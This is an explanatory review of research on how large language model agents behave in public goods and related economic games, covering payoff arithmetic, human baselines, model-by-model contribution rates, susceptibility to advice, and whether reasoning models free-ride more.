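# Cooperation and susceptibility to advice of LLM agents in public goods games

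## The public goods game, contributions and advice

A public goods game is an economic experiment about paying for something that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they contributed. Each player receives a sum of money or tokens, the endowment, and decides how much of it to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed factor, the multiplier, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the 1970s to study taxation, charity and other situations in which private and common interests conflict.

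Researchers have recently also had large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the game. A model that makes decisions in this way, often over many rounds, is called an LLM agent. These agents increasingly work with people and with each other, so researchers want to know how much they contribute without guidance and how much advice can change their contributions.

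### What each player earns

Let $e$ stand for the endowment, $c_i$ for the amount that player $i$ contributes, $m$ for the multiplier and $N$ for the number of players. Player $i$ then earns

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{m \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

The first term is what the player keeps, and the second is an equal share of the multiplied pool. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the game from behavioural economics and use this formula for their LLM agents.

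A player who puts one token in the pool gets $m/N$ tokens back. Economists call $m/N$ the marginal per capita return (MPCR). *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, traces the name to a 1984 paper by Isaac, Walker and Thomas. If the MPCR is below 1, the player loses $1 - m/N$ on every token contributed, regardless of what the others contribute. Contributing nothing is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays best against any choices the others might make.

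The group's arithmetic runs the other way. Adding up the payoffs of all players gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i = Ne + (m-1)\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

so each contributed token raises the group's total by $m - 1$. That is a gain whenever the multiplier exceeds 1, or in other words whenever the MPCR exceeds $1/N$. With an MPCR between $1/N$ and 1, then, giving nothing pays the individual best and giving everything pays the group best. Below that range a contribution is a waste even for the group, and above it a selfish player would contribute everything too.

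Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, which makes the MPCR 0.4.

| Contributions | Pool | After multiplying | Share for each | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 80 | 128 | 32 | 32 each |
| Nobody gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 each |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 60 | 96 | 24 | 24 for each contributor, 44 for the free-rider |
| All four give 10 | 40 | 64 | 16 | 26 each |
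| Three give 10, one gives 5 | 35 | 56 | 14 | 24 for each of the three, 29 for the fourth |

The third row shows free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. The last two rows show a milder case, in which a player cuts a contribution from 10 tokens to 5. The player keeps 5 more tokens but gets 2 fewer from the pool, a gain of 3. The other three players lose 2 each, so the group loses 3 in total. Competitive advice that led one player to make this cut would benefit that player at the others' expense. If all four players followed it, each would end up with 23 tokens instead of 26.

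Because the MPCR depends on group size, incentives can differ considerably between two experiments with the same multiplier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also use 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, but their seven agents choose between two groups each round. A contributed token returns 0.8 tokens to the contributor in a group of two and about 0.23 in a group of seven.

### All or nothing, once or many times

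The example above is a continuous game, in which players may contribute any amount up to the endowment (in practice, any whole number of tokens). In a binary game, they can only give all 20 tokens (cooperate) or none (defect). With two players, the binary game is usually the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Ledyard's illustration, with an MPCR of 0.75, two contributors earn 6 each and two defectors earn 4 each. If only one player contributes, the contributor earns 3 and the defector earns 7.

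A contribution rate of 50% means different things in the two games. In a binary game, where players give all or nothing, it means that half of the choices were full contributions. In a continuous game, it is the average contribution share, the part of the endowment that a player contributes, and may result from everyone giving half. People also seem to give more when they can choose an amount. Ledyard cites two experiments in which contributions rose once players no longer had to give all or nothing, one of them in a game where the pool had to reach a threshold. The binary game also hides small shifts, which is one reason the same influence may affect contributions differently in the two games.

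Repetition also changes the incentive to contribute. In a one-shot game, which is played only once, a selfish player does best by giving nothing. When the same group plays again, contributing now may lead the others to contribute more later. In theory, this motive disappears if everyone knows which round is the last. A selfish player gives nothing in the last round, so contributing in the round before it can't raise later contributions, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, doesn't apply to a game with no fixed end because there is no known last round to start from.

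Experimenters have tried to isolate the strategic motive by comparing fixed groups with groups that they reshuffle every round. Ledyard reports one such experiment by James Andreoni, in which groups of five played ten rounds and each player had 50 tokens per round. Fixed groups gave less, with average contributions falling from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, compared with 25.4 to 12.2 in reshuffled groups. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies with 711 groups and found the opposite: fixed groups contributed more. The pooled result deserves more weight than one experiment. Still, Andreoni's reshuffled players also started by contributing about half of their tokens, even though they had no reputation to build.

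### How much people contribute

In the simplest experiment that Ledyard describes, four students receive five dollars each and put their contributions in envelopes, and the experimenter doubles the total. Some students give everything, some give nothing and some give an amount in between, but together they usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the maximum. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants and found a similar average first-round contribution of 49% (95% confidence interval 47.2% to 51.0%). Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. If the decline were linear, they would be about 27% in round ten.

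Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, ran the four-player game with the same endowment and multiplier as the example above. Participants who saw their own earnings after each round reduced their contributions from 49% of their endowment (nearly 10 tokens) to 18% (fewer than 4) over nine rounds.

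These averages hide a strong effect of the MPCR. In the 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, contributions fell from 43% to 17% over ten rounds at an MPCR of 0.3, but only from 60% to 57% at 0.75. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) varied the MPCR in twelve steps from 0.367 to 0.833, with groups of three and new partners every round. Contributions fell from 38% to 17% at the lowest value and from 68% to 61% at the highest. Averaged over all rounds, they rose steeply with the MPCR up to about 0.55 and hardly at all beyond 0.7. A model that contributes 60% is therefore more generous than people are at an MPCR of 0.4, but about as generous at 0.8.

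The decline is usually explained by conditional cooperation, meaning that people contribute more when others contribute more. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) gave this explanation much of its present form. Researchers look for the pattern with the strategy method, in which participants state in advance how much they would give for each level of contribution by the others. If people give slightly less than they expect the others to give, contributions fall even in a group with no outright free-riders. For example, if four players each contribute 10 tokens in the first round and then always give 80% of the previous round's average, each contributes 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

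A rival explanation is that many participants misunderstand the game at first, contribute by mistake, and learn from their earnings to contribute less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin have the most direct evidence for this. They had 616 participants play one round with computers that chose at random, where contributing could help nobody, and 82% still contributed, giving 41% of the endowment on average. Only a quarter knew that a player's most profitable contribution does not depend on what the others do. In the rounds with real people, contributions fell faster among those who saw only their own earnings (3.6 points a round) than among those who saw only what others gave (1.9 points), although conditional cooperators should respond to what others give. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, also conclude that changing beliefs about the other players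 cannot alone explain the decline.

There is good evidence that many people cooperate conditionally on what others do, but real doubt about whether this causes the decline in contributions. The human figure of 49% probably reflects both goodwill and misunderstanding, so when a model contributes half of its endowment, its contribution does not necessarily have the same causes.

### How a language model plays

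A researcher has a model play by writing the rules into a prompt, the text the model responds to, and asking for its contribution as a number. A program reads the number from the reply, collects the other players' numbers, calculates the payoffs and writes the results into the next prompt. The model usually has no memory between these requests, so it can react only to the parts of earlier rounds that the program includes in the prompt.

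Studies differ in what information they give the agents each round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give each agent the rules, its own decisions, reasoning and results from the last five rounds, and anonymous data on everyone else. They reshuffle the labels every round so that no agent can build a reputation. The agent returns a decision with a written justification. The prompt mentions no goal or norm, which makes the agents' contributions easier to interpret as the models' own tendency. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, copies a well-known design from human experiments (four players, 20 tokens, an MPCR of 0.4, ten rounds) and shows each model its own history and the others' anonymous contributions. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to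 create more detailed characters. Each agent has a name, a public and a private biography and an initial plan, and can talk to agents in the same location.

A model's replies also vary from run to run, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Researchers therefore repeat each game and report averages. Teo runs 24 groups of four for each combination of settings, the same number as in the human sample he compares them with.

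Even when the rules are identical, experiments with models differ from laboratory experiments in payment and often in procedure. Burton-Chellew and Guérin paid their participants half a Swiss franc for every 20 tokens, whereas a model's earnings are only a figure in a prompt. Researchers also often ask models for a justification or a belief along with the contribution, which may change how much the models contribute. Zelmer found that people contribute less in experiments that first ask them what they expect the others to do.

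### Advice and other influences

A model's baseline is the amount it contributes when it is given the rules but no advice, role or loaded wording. At least five kinds of influence can move a model away from its baseline, and experimenters do not always separate them.

Advice is a message recommending how to play, which the player is free to ignore. Cooperative advice urges players to contribute, for instance by pointing out that everyone earns more if everyone contributes, and competitive advice urges them to keep their tokens. A player is not free to ignore an instruction, so if the user orders a model to contribute 15 tokens or to maximise its own earnings, the experiment measures obedience. An assigned role tells the model who it is. A biography of a generous neighbour or a ruthless trader, for example, suggests how much to contribute without naming an amount. Framing changes the description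 of the game but not the payoffs. Sreedhar and colleagues change the game's name, and Teo words the prompt in a neutral, cooperative or competitive way. The other players also influence the model through what they contribute and what they say.

Some of these influences strongly affect human players. Ledyard lists only two factors with a large and repeatable effect, communication among the players and the MPCR. In an early study from his survey, a binary game by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 31% of players cooperated without discussion and 71% with it. Zelmer found that positive framing also raises contributions. Moral suasion is the closest item to advice on Ledyard's list, and he put a question mark beside it because he believed nobody had yet measured its effect.

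The five influences are harder to separate for a model than for a person, because they all arrive as text. The sentence "a good player contributes most of the tokens" is close to an instruction in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, but it is advice if it comes from a stranger with no authority over the model. If a model follows the sentence in the system prompt, that is weak evidence of how it would respond to the same sentence from a stranger.

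Susceptibility is how far an influence moves a choice from its baseline. A model that gives 10 of 20 tokens at baseline and 5 after competitive advice has moved by 25 percentage points. However, the baseline limits how far a model can move. A model that already gives all 20 tokens cannot give more after cooperative advice, and one that gives none cannot give less after competitive advice, so an unchanged contribution in either case is not evidence that the model resists advice.

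## The view that language models cooperate by default

One view is that language models cooperate by default and keep their tokens only under an outside influence, such as competitive advice or an order to maximise profit. Many models given only the rules contribute well above the zero expected of a self-interested player, and sometimes more than people do. Their stated reasons often include fairness and the gains to the whole group.

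Training is a plausible cause of this cooperation. Teo compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to carry out requests. The instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round. The other settings he varied (model size, temperature, wording and numerical precision) each had a smaller effect on first-round contributions.

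High contributions alone don't establish that language models cooperate by default. A model might contribute half of its endowment because this benefits the group, or because half is an obvious number to choose. These explanations predict different behaviour when the payoffs change, so studies need to measure both how much models contribute and what makes them contribute more or less.

### Differences between models

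*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. Three of these ten are public goods games in which four players each contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. Even at 0.8, a player loses 0.2 tokens on every token contributed, so contributing nothing is the self-interested choice, although Affonso describes this return as above the cost of contributing.

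Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 25 models exceeded both human averages that Affonso uses for comparison: 37% cooperation in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and 37.7% of the endowment contributed in public goods games.

However, Affonso averages these rates over all ten cooperation games, so a model with a rate of 70% does not necessarily contribute 70% of its tokens in a public goods game. Four of the ten are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player can only cooperate or defect. The others include harvesting from a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. One of the paper's figures labels the same percentages as Prisoner's Dilemma rates.

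The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played against each other and against fixed strategies such as "always defect". Nine costlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, once per combination. The choice of opponents matters because most of the models cooperated far more often after an opponent had cooperated. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. In the rounds used to calculate these figures, Opus's opponents had cooperated 72% of the time and Haiku's 50%.

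These figures imply that, against opponents who cooperated half of the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%. The gap would be 12 percentage points instead of the reported 32. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the first round and some opponents were reacting to the model. But it casts doubt on Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models much more cooperative. Opponents' behavior is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because the model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponents had cooperated.

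Cooperation rates also changed sharply between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both pairs come from the sixteen models that played the same set of opponents, so these comparisons are fairer than the one between Opus and Haiku. They suggest that any default belongs to a particular version of a model and not to language models in general.

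The models' written explanations are consistent with their choices. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words and "mutual benefit" 3.2 times, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 times for GPT-5 Nano, which more often wrote "optimal" and "equilibrium". These word counts are weak evidence about motives, because a model can produce a suitable justification for a choice that has some other cause.

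### What happens inside one model

Researchers can better identify what causes a model's choices by changing its internal activity and seeing whether the choices change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings can be inspected. They began with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split 100 dollars with a stranger who has no say.

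Without an assigned role, the model gave away 46.4% on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "a selfish decision maker". This is good evidence that the model is generous by default, at least in this game, because it gave almost as much without a role as it did when described as generous. People typically give 20% to 30%, according to Affonso's summary of the human evidence.

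Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared the activity under the generous and selfish prompts, repeated the comparison with eight variations of the prompts, and picked out 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that differed consistently. Some made the model more likely to produce words such as "split", "half" and "equal", and others made it more likely to produce words such as "zero" and "nothing".

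To test whether these features affected the gift, the researchers gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. The average gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%. The opposite replacement made the model more generous under the selfish prompt.

They also sorted the features by the kind of task that activated them most. Replacing the features associated with multi-step reasoning, such as solving maths problems, lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing those associated with quicker judgements, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, lowered it by only 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 points for a random set of the remaining features. Most of the features linked to fair division were in the reasoning group. Sharing in this model therefore does not look like a reflex that reasoning would override, although the researchers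 warn against reading human thought processes into these labels.

The same features influenced contributions in a one-shot public goods game in which four players each had 20 dollars and the MPCR was 0.5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference in the model's activity between the generous and selfish prompts and added it to the activity under a neutral prompt. This raised contributions, and subtracting the difference lowered them. The same intervention barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model choose larger or smaller numbers. The researchers report the model's baseline without the intervention as a plotted distribution of contributions, not an average share.

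The same model was less generous in the trust game, in which a player can send money to a recipient, the amount triples, and the recipient may return some of it. The model sent only 16.4% of its endowment, whereas people send about half. This is strange for a generally cooperative player, because the model gave away almost half of its money in the dictator game, where nothing comes back. One possible explanation is that the model tends to choose an equal split, which is easier to see in the dictator game than in the trust game.

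### Whether contributions follow the payoffs

People contribute more when the MPCR is higher, and models should too if they contribute in order to help the group. But in *MAgIC*, a 2023 benchmark of language models in multiplayer games by Xu, Hu and colleagues, models did not invest more as the multiplier rose. This result is mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 are much weaker than today's, but newer models show a similar insensitivity in a related game.

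*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a collective-risk game, a type of game designed to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. They get nothing back from the pool. If it reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining units; otherwise, everyone loses them with a fixed probability, called the risk. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. Unlike in an ordinary public goods game, contributions help only if their total reaches the target. Players choose among three contribution levels, which puts the game between a binary and a continuous one.

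Whether the group should contribute depends on the risk. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 36 units at a risk of 10%, but only 4 units at a risk of 90%. The two options have the same expected payoff at a risk of 50%. The group does best by contributing nothing if the risk is lower than that, and by meeting the target exactly if it is higher.

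Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B each contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. The fifth model, xAI's Grok 4.20, contributed about 35 units on average at risks of 10% and 90%. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

A cautious player might reasonably contribute at 10% risk, preferring a certain 20 units to a small chance of losing everything. But when the risk is zero, contributions protect nobody and are lost, so neither caution nor concern for the group can justify them. Haiku still contributed 20.9 units, Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

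The wording of the prompt does not explain most of this cooperation. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target and contained two hints at an equal split. Removing the hints did not lower any model's contribution, and replacing the loaded phrases with neutral ones changed little at zero risk. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered had a larger effect. At zero risk, Haiku's contribution fell to 0.3 units, Flash-Lite's to 1.4 and Qwen's to 4.8, while Grok still contributed 36.7.

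The original prompt did not give players a goal. Most models apparently assumed that the task called for contributing, much as a helpful assistant would, and some stopped contributing once they were given a different goal. This supports the idea of a default, but suggests that the default is more an assumption about the task than a concern for other players. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and did not test the opposite instruction, to maximise the group's payoff.

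When asked separately whether it was better on average to pay an equal share and reach the target or to pay nothing and miss it, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. They still contributed the same amounts, so a failure to work out the payoffs does not fully explain why the models contributed at low risk. With a stated goal, only Luna used what it knew about the payoffs, contributing 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 units at 90%.

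Some models also kept contributing when it could no longer help the group. In one set of games, each model played with five scripted partners who always contributed 4 units, enough to reach the target without the model. Once the pool reached the target, Haiku and Flash-Lite contributed about 1 unit or less, but Qwen contributed another 8.1 units on average and Grok another 16.2. The prompt listed all earlier contributions but not the running total, so addition errors may explain some of this waste.

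Huynh and colleagues use "default" to describe a contribution that hardly varies with the risk, whatever the motive. By that definition, their results support the view that models cooperate by default. They also undermine the more flattering reading of that view, because contributing when nobody benefits is not cooperation in any useful sense.

### Whether contributions follow the other players

People usually contribute less as a game goes on, but Teo describes models as "static level-k players". Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they do about the other players. A level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best choice against level-0 players, a level-2 player against level-1 players, and so on.

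In a guessing game called the beauty contest, for example, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose 50 on average, a level-1 player chooses 33 and a level-2 player chooses 22. In the original experiment, people's first guesses averaged about 37. A static player stays at the same level throughout a repeated game instead of adjusting to what the others do.

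The theory fits public goods games less well. Because contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, a selfish level-1 player would already choose it, and further reasoning would not change that choice. Teo instead measured how strongly a model's contribution depends on what the others contribute, which is a measure of conditional cooperation. He applied the strategy method to Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, varying the other players' average contribution from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2.

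The largest model he tested this way, with 32 billion parameters, raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each additional token that the others contributed, depending on the temperature. This is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for human conditional cooperators. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, raised its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens. So a larger model can respond to other players about as strongly as people do, at least when it is told what they contribute.

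Over ten rounds, however, the models behaved differently from people. In the human experiment that Teo copied, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens from the first round to the last, but the models' contributions rose slightly at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. He concludes that models do not revise their expectations during a game.

Flat contributions do not prove that language models cooperate by default, because each group consisted of copies of the same model with the same settings. Suppose every player contributes 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If all four start at 10 tokens, they will contribute 10 tokens in every round, even though each is responding to the others. In a more mixed human group, the same kind of response can make contributions decline.

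The last round offers better evidence because the strategic motive to contribute is gone by then. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was playing the final round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. It did contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. The model seems to have learned that cooperation generally makes more sense in open-ended games, but not to apply that reasoning to a particular round.

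Some larger models react to the final round. In Affonso's ten-round games, with binary and continuous games combined, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten, which shows that much of its cooperation depended on future rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, whereas people cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction.

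Evidence that models imitate people well comes mainly from binary games. Cera Palatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*, found that a Llama model closely reproduced human cooperation rates in two-player binary games, while a Qwen model stayed closer to the predictions of standard game theory. The match is only weak evidence of how much the models would contribute in a continuous game. In Teo's continuous game, none of the 360 combinations of settings reproduced the human distribution of contributions.

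### The baselines compared

The table lists baseline results from these experiments. For the collective-risk game, it shows contributions under the neutral wording, which is the closest condition to a baseline.

| Study | Model | Players | Endowment | MPCR | Rounds | Baseline contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso, April 2026 | 25 models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 10 tokens | 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 | 10 | Combined with other games: 1.5% to 71.5% cooperation |
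| Zhang and colleagues, April 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 20 dollars | 0.5 | 1 | Shown as a distribution |
| Teo, June 2026 | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | 4 | 20 tokens per round | 0.4 | 10 | Rises by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, averaged over all settings |
| Huynh and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 40 units for the whole game | None (target of 120 units) | 10 | 45% at zero risk, 53% at positive risk |
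| Same | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 40 units | None | 10 | 50% and 50% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 40 units | None | 10 | 1% and 49% |
| Same | Qwen3-235B | 6 | 40 units | None | 10 | 45% and 47% |
| Same | Grok 4.20 | 6 | 40 units | None | 10 | Over 99% in both cases |

The five models in the collective-risk game can be compared directly because they played under the same rules and prompts. The "positive risk" figures average games at risks of 10% and 90%. With ten games per condition, small differences between the models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Luna and the others at zero risk is far too large for that.

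Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable. Affonso's rates mix binary and continuous choices, and his description of the public goods game is ambiguous. He writes that the total is multiplied by the MPCR and then shared equally, which taken literally would make every contribution a loss for the group as well as for the contributor. Teo's averages cover more than the baseline because they include base models and prompts with cooperative or competitive wording. Zhang and colleagues' model made a single decision and could answer only with a number, whereas the models in the repeated games saw what the other players had contributed in earlier rounds.

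The shares contributed in the collective-risk game also depend on its target. The group needs 120 units, half of its combined endowment of 240, so a model that divides the target equally will contribute 50% whether or not it is generous. With a target of 60 units, the same model would contribute 25%, but Huynh and colleagues did not vary the target. We therefore can't infer from the figures of around 50% whether these models would contribute half of their tokens in an ordinary public goods game, which has no target to suggest an amount.

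## The view that reasoning turns models into free-riders

Another view is that language models cooperate only until they reason through the game. A model that works out the payoffs will identify keeping every token as the dominant strategy and follow it, so models cooperate less as they get better at reasoning. On this view, ordinary chatbots are generous partly because they fail to work out the payoffs.

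Most of the evidence comes from comparing ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models have often contributed much less. But they also differ from ordinary models in their training, and usually in their age, so their lower contributions don't by themselves show that reasoning is the cause.

### Free-riding in a game with punishment and reward

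The main evidence from a continuous game comes from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with human participants. Seven copies of the same model play for 15 rounds. In each round, the agents first choose between two groups, only one of which lets its members punish and reward each other. Each agent then contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6.

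Every agent has another 20 tokens each round. In the group with sanctions, members see what the others contributed and can spend these tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away 3. If all agents contribute everything and nobody uses sanctions, each earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes, each earns 40.

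The sanctions change the incentives. When all seven agents are in the same group, an agent gains about 0.77 tokens for each token it keeps but loses 3 for each punishment token it receives. Contributing can therefore earn an agent more if the others punish low contributors. But punishing also costs the punisher tokens, so a selfish agent would leave it to the others, and a group of selfish agents would neither punish nor contribute.

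| Player | Type | Mean contribution (of 20) | Contribution share | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 18.3 | 92% | 93% (final rounds) | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 94% | Over 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 69% | 98% | 0% |
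| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 27% | 28% | 69% |

The ordinary models contributed 77% of their endowment on average. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, averaged 48%, with o3-mini counted separately at each effort setting, which controls how long it reasons. Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Most figures are averages of five runs, but the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini.

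People contributed far more in this game than in games without sanctions, where they start by contributing about half of their endowment. To enforce cooperation, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

Contributions rose over time among the four ordinary models. They fell to zero among copies of o1-mini, which also abandoned the group with sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between giving and keeping. Only o1-mini behaved as the view predicts. An agent that gives 10 tokens in every round hasn't acted on the discovery that it would earn more by keeping them.

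The agents' explanations fit the view better. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their contributions. Where contributions rose, 91.5% of the explanations appealed to cooperation, compared with 28.1% where contributions fell. But 84.5% of the explanations from the cooperative models also appealed to maximising payoffs. Llama-3.3-70B's explanation for giving all 20 tokens was partly that a larger pool would raise its own payoff. This is a mistake, leaving aside any effect on the other agents, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor. o1-mini's explanation for giving nothing got this part of the arithmetic right. So some of the cooperation among ordinary models may rest on an error that better reasoning would remove, much as some people contribute because they misunderstand the game.

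The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high effort, although the view predicts a fall. At high effort, agents gave at least 15 tokens in 66% of their decisions and 5 or fewer in 30%. They earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed. Without punishment, their contributions would have brought them about 47.5 tokens, so each agent lost roughly 10 tokens a round to it. With a single run, it is hard to say whether longer reasoning produces such conflicts or whether this group had an unlucky start.

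The researchers also varied the multiplier, with one run per setting. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its endowment whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. o1-mini's contribution fell from 27% to 7% of its endowment when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, although each unit contributed then returned more to the contributor. People contribute more when the multiplier rises. The difference between the two models therefore does not depend on one choice of payoffs, but neither model responded to the multiplier as people do.

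### Adding reasoning to the same model

A more direct test is to take a model that normally answers at once and make it reason first. Li and Shirado (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They took their title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute. Psychologists still dispute whether this means people are cooperative by instinct and selfish on reflection.

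Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o in a one-shot game in which four players each start with 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them. The pool doubles, so the MPCR is 0.5. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate dropped by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15 steps. In another test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and consider the outcomes before answering again lowered the likelihood of cooperation by 57.7%.

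This test is the strongest evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the model, the rules and the payoffs stayed the same. But a model that contributes 96% of the time can hardly change except by contributing less, so anything that made its answers less predictable would look like a loss of cooperation. Asking the model to reflect may also imply that its first answer was wrong. Running the same test on a model that starts by keeping its points would show whether reflection makes models selfish or just makes them change their answers.

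The content of the reasoning matters too. In one trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o went through the consequences of cooperating and defecting, compared them, and ended with a step about uncertainty and ensuring its self-interest. The prompt had not told it to pursue its self-interest. Reasoning can apparently change what a model tries to achieve as well as how accurately it calculates, and the argument from dominance covers only the calculation.

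Li and Shirado also compared three ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each model cooperated in two binary games, and the average share it gave away in the dictator game, where it could choose any amount.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | Public goods game (binary) | Prisoner's Dilemma (binary) | Dictator game (any amount) |
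|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% | 49% and 28% |

The reasoning model was less cooperative in every pair. The drop was much smaller in the dictator game for the OpenAI and Google models, perhaps because a player who can choose an amount can compromise, although that is not the only difference between the dictator game and the others. The fall from 96% to 20% is therefore weak evidence of how much o1 would contribute in a continuous public goods game.

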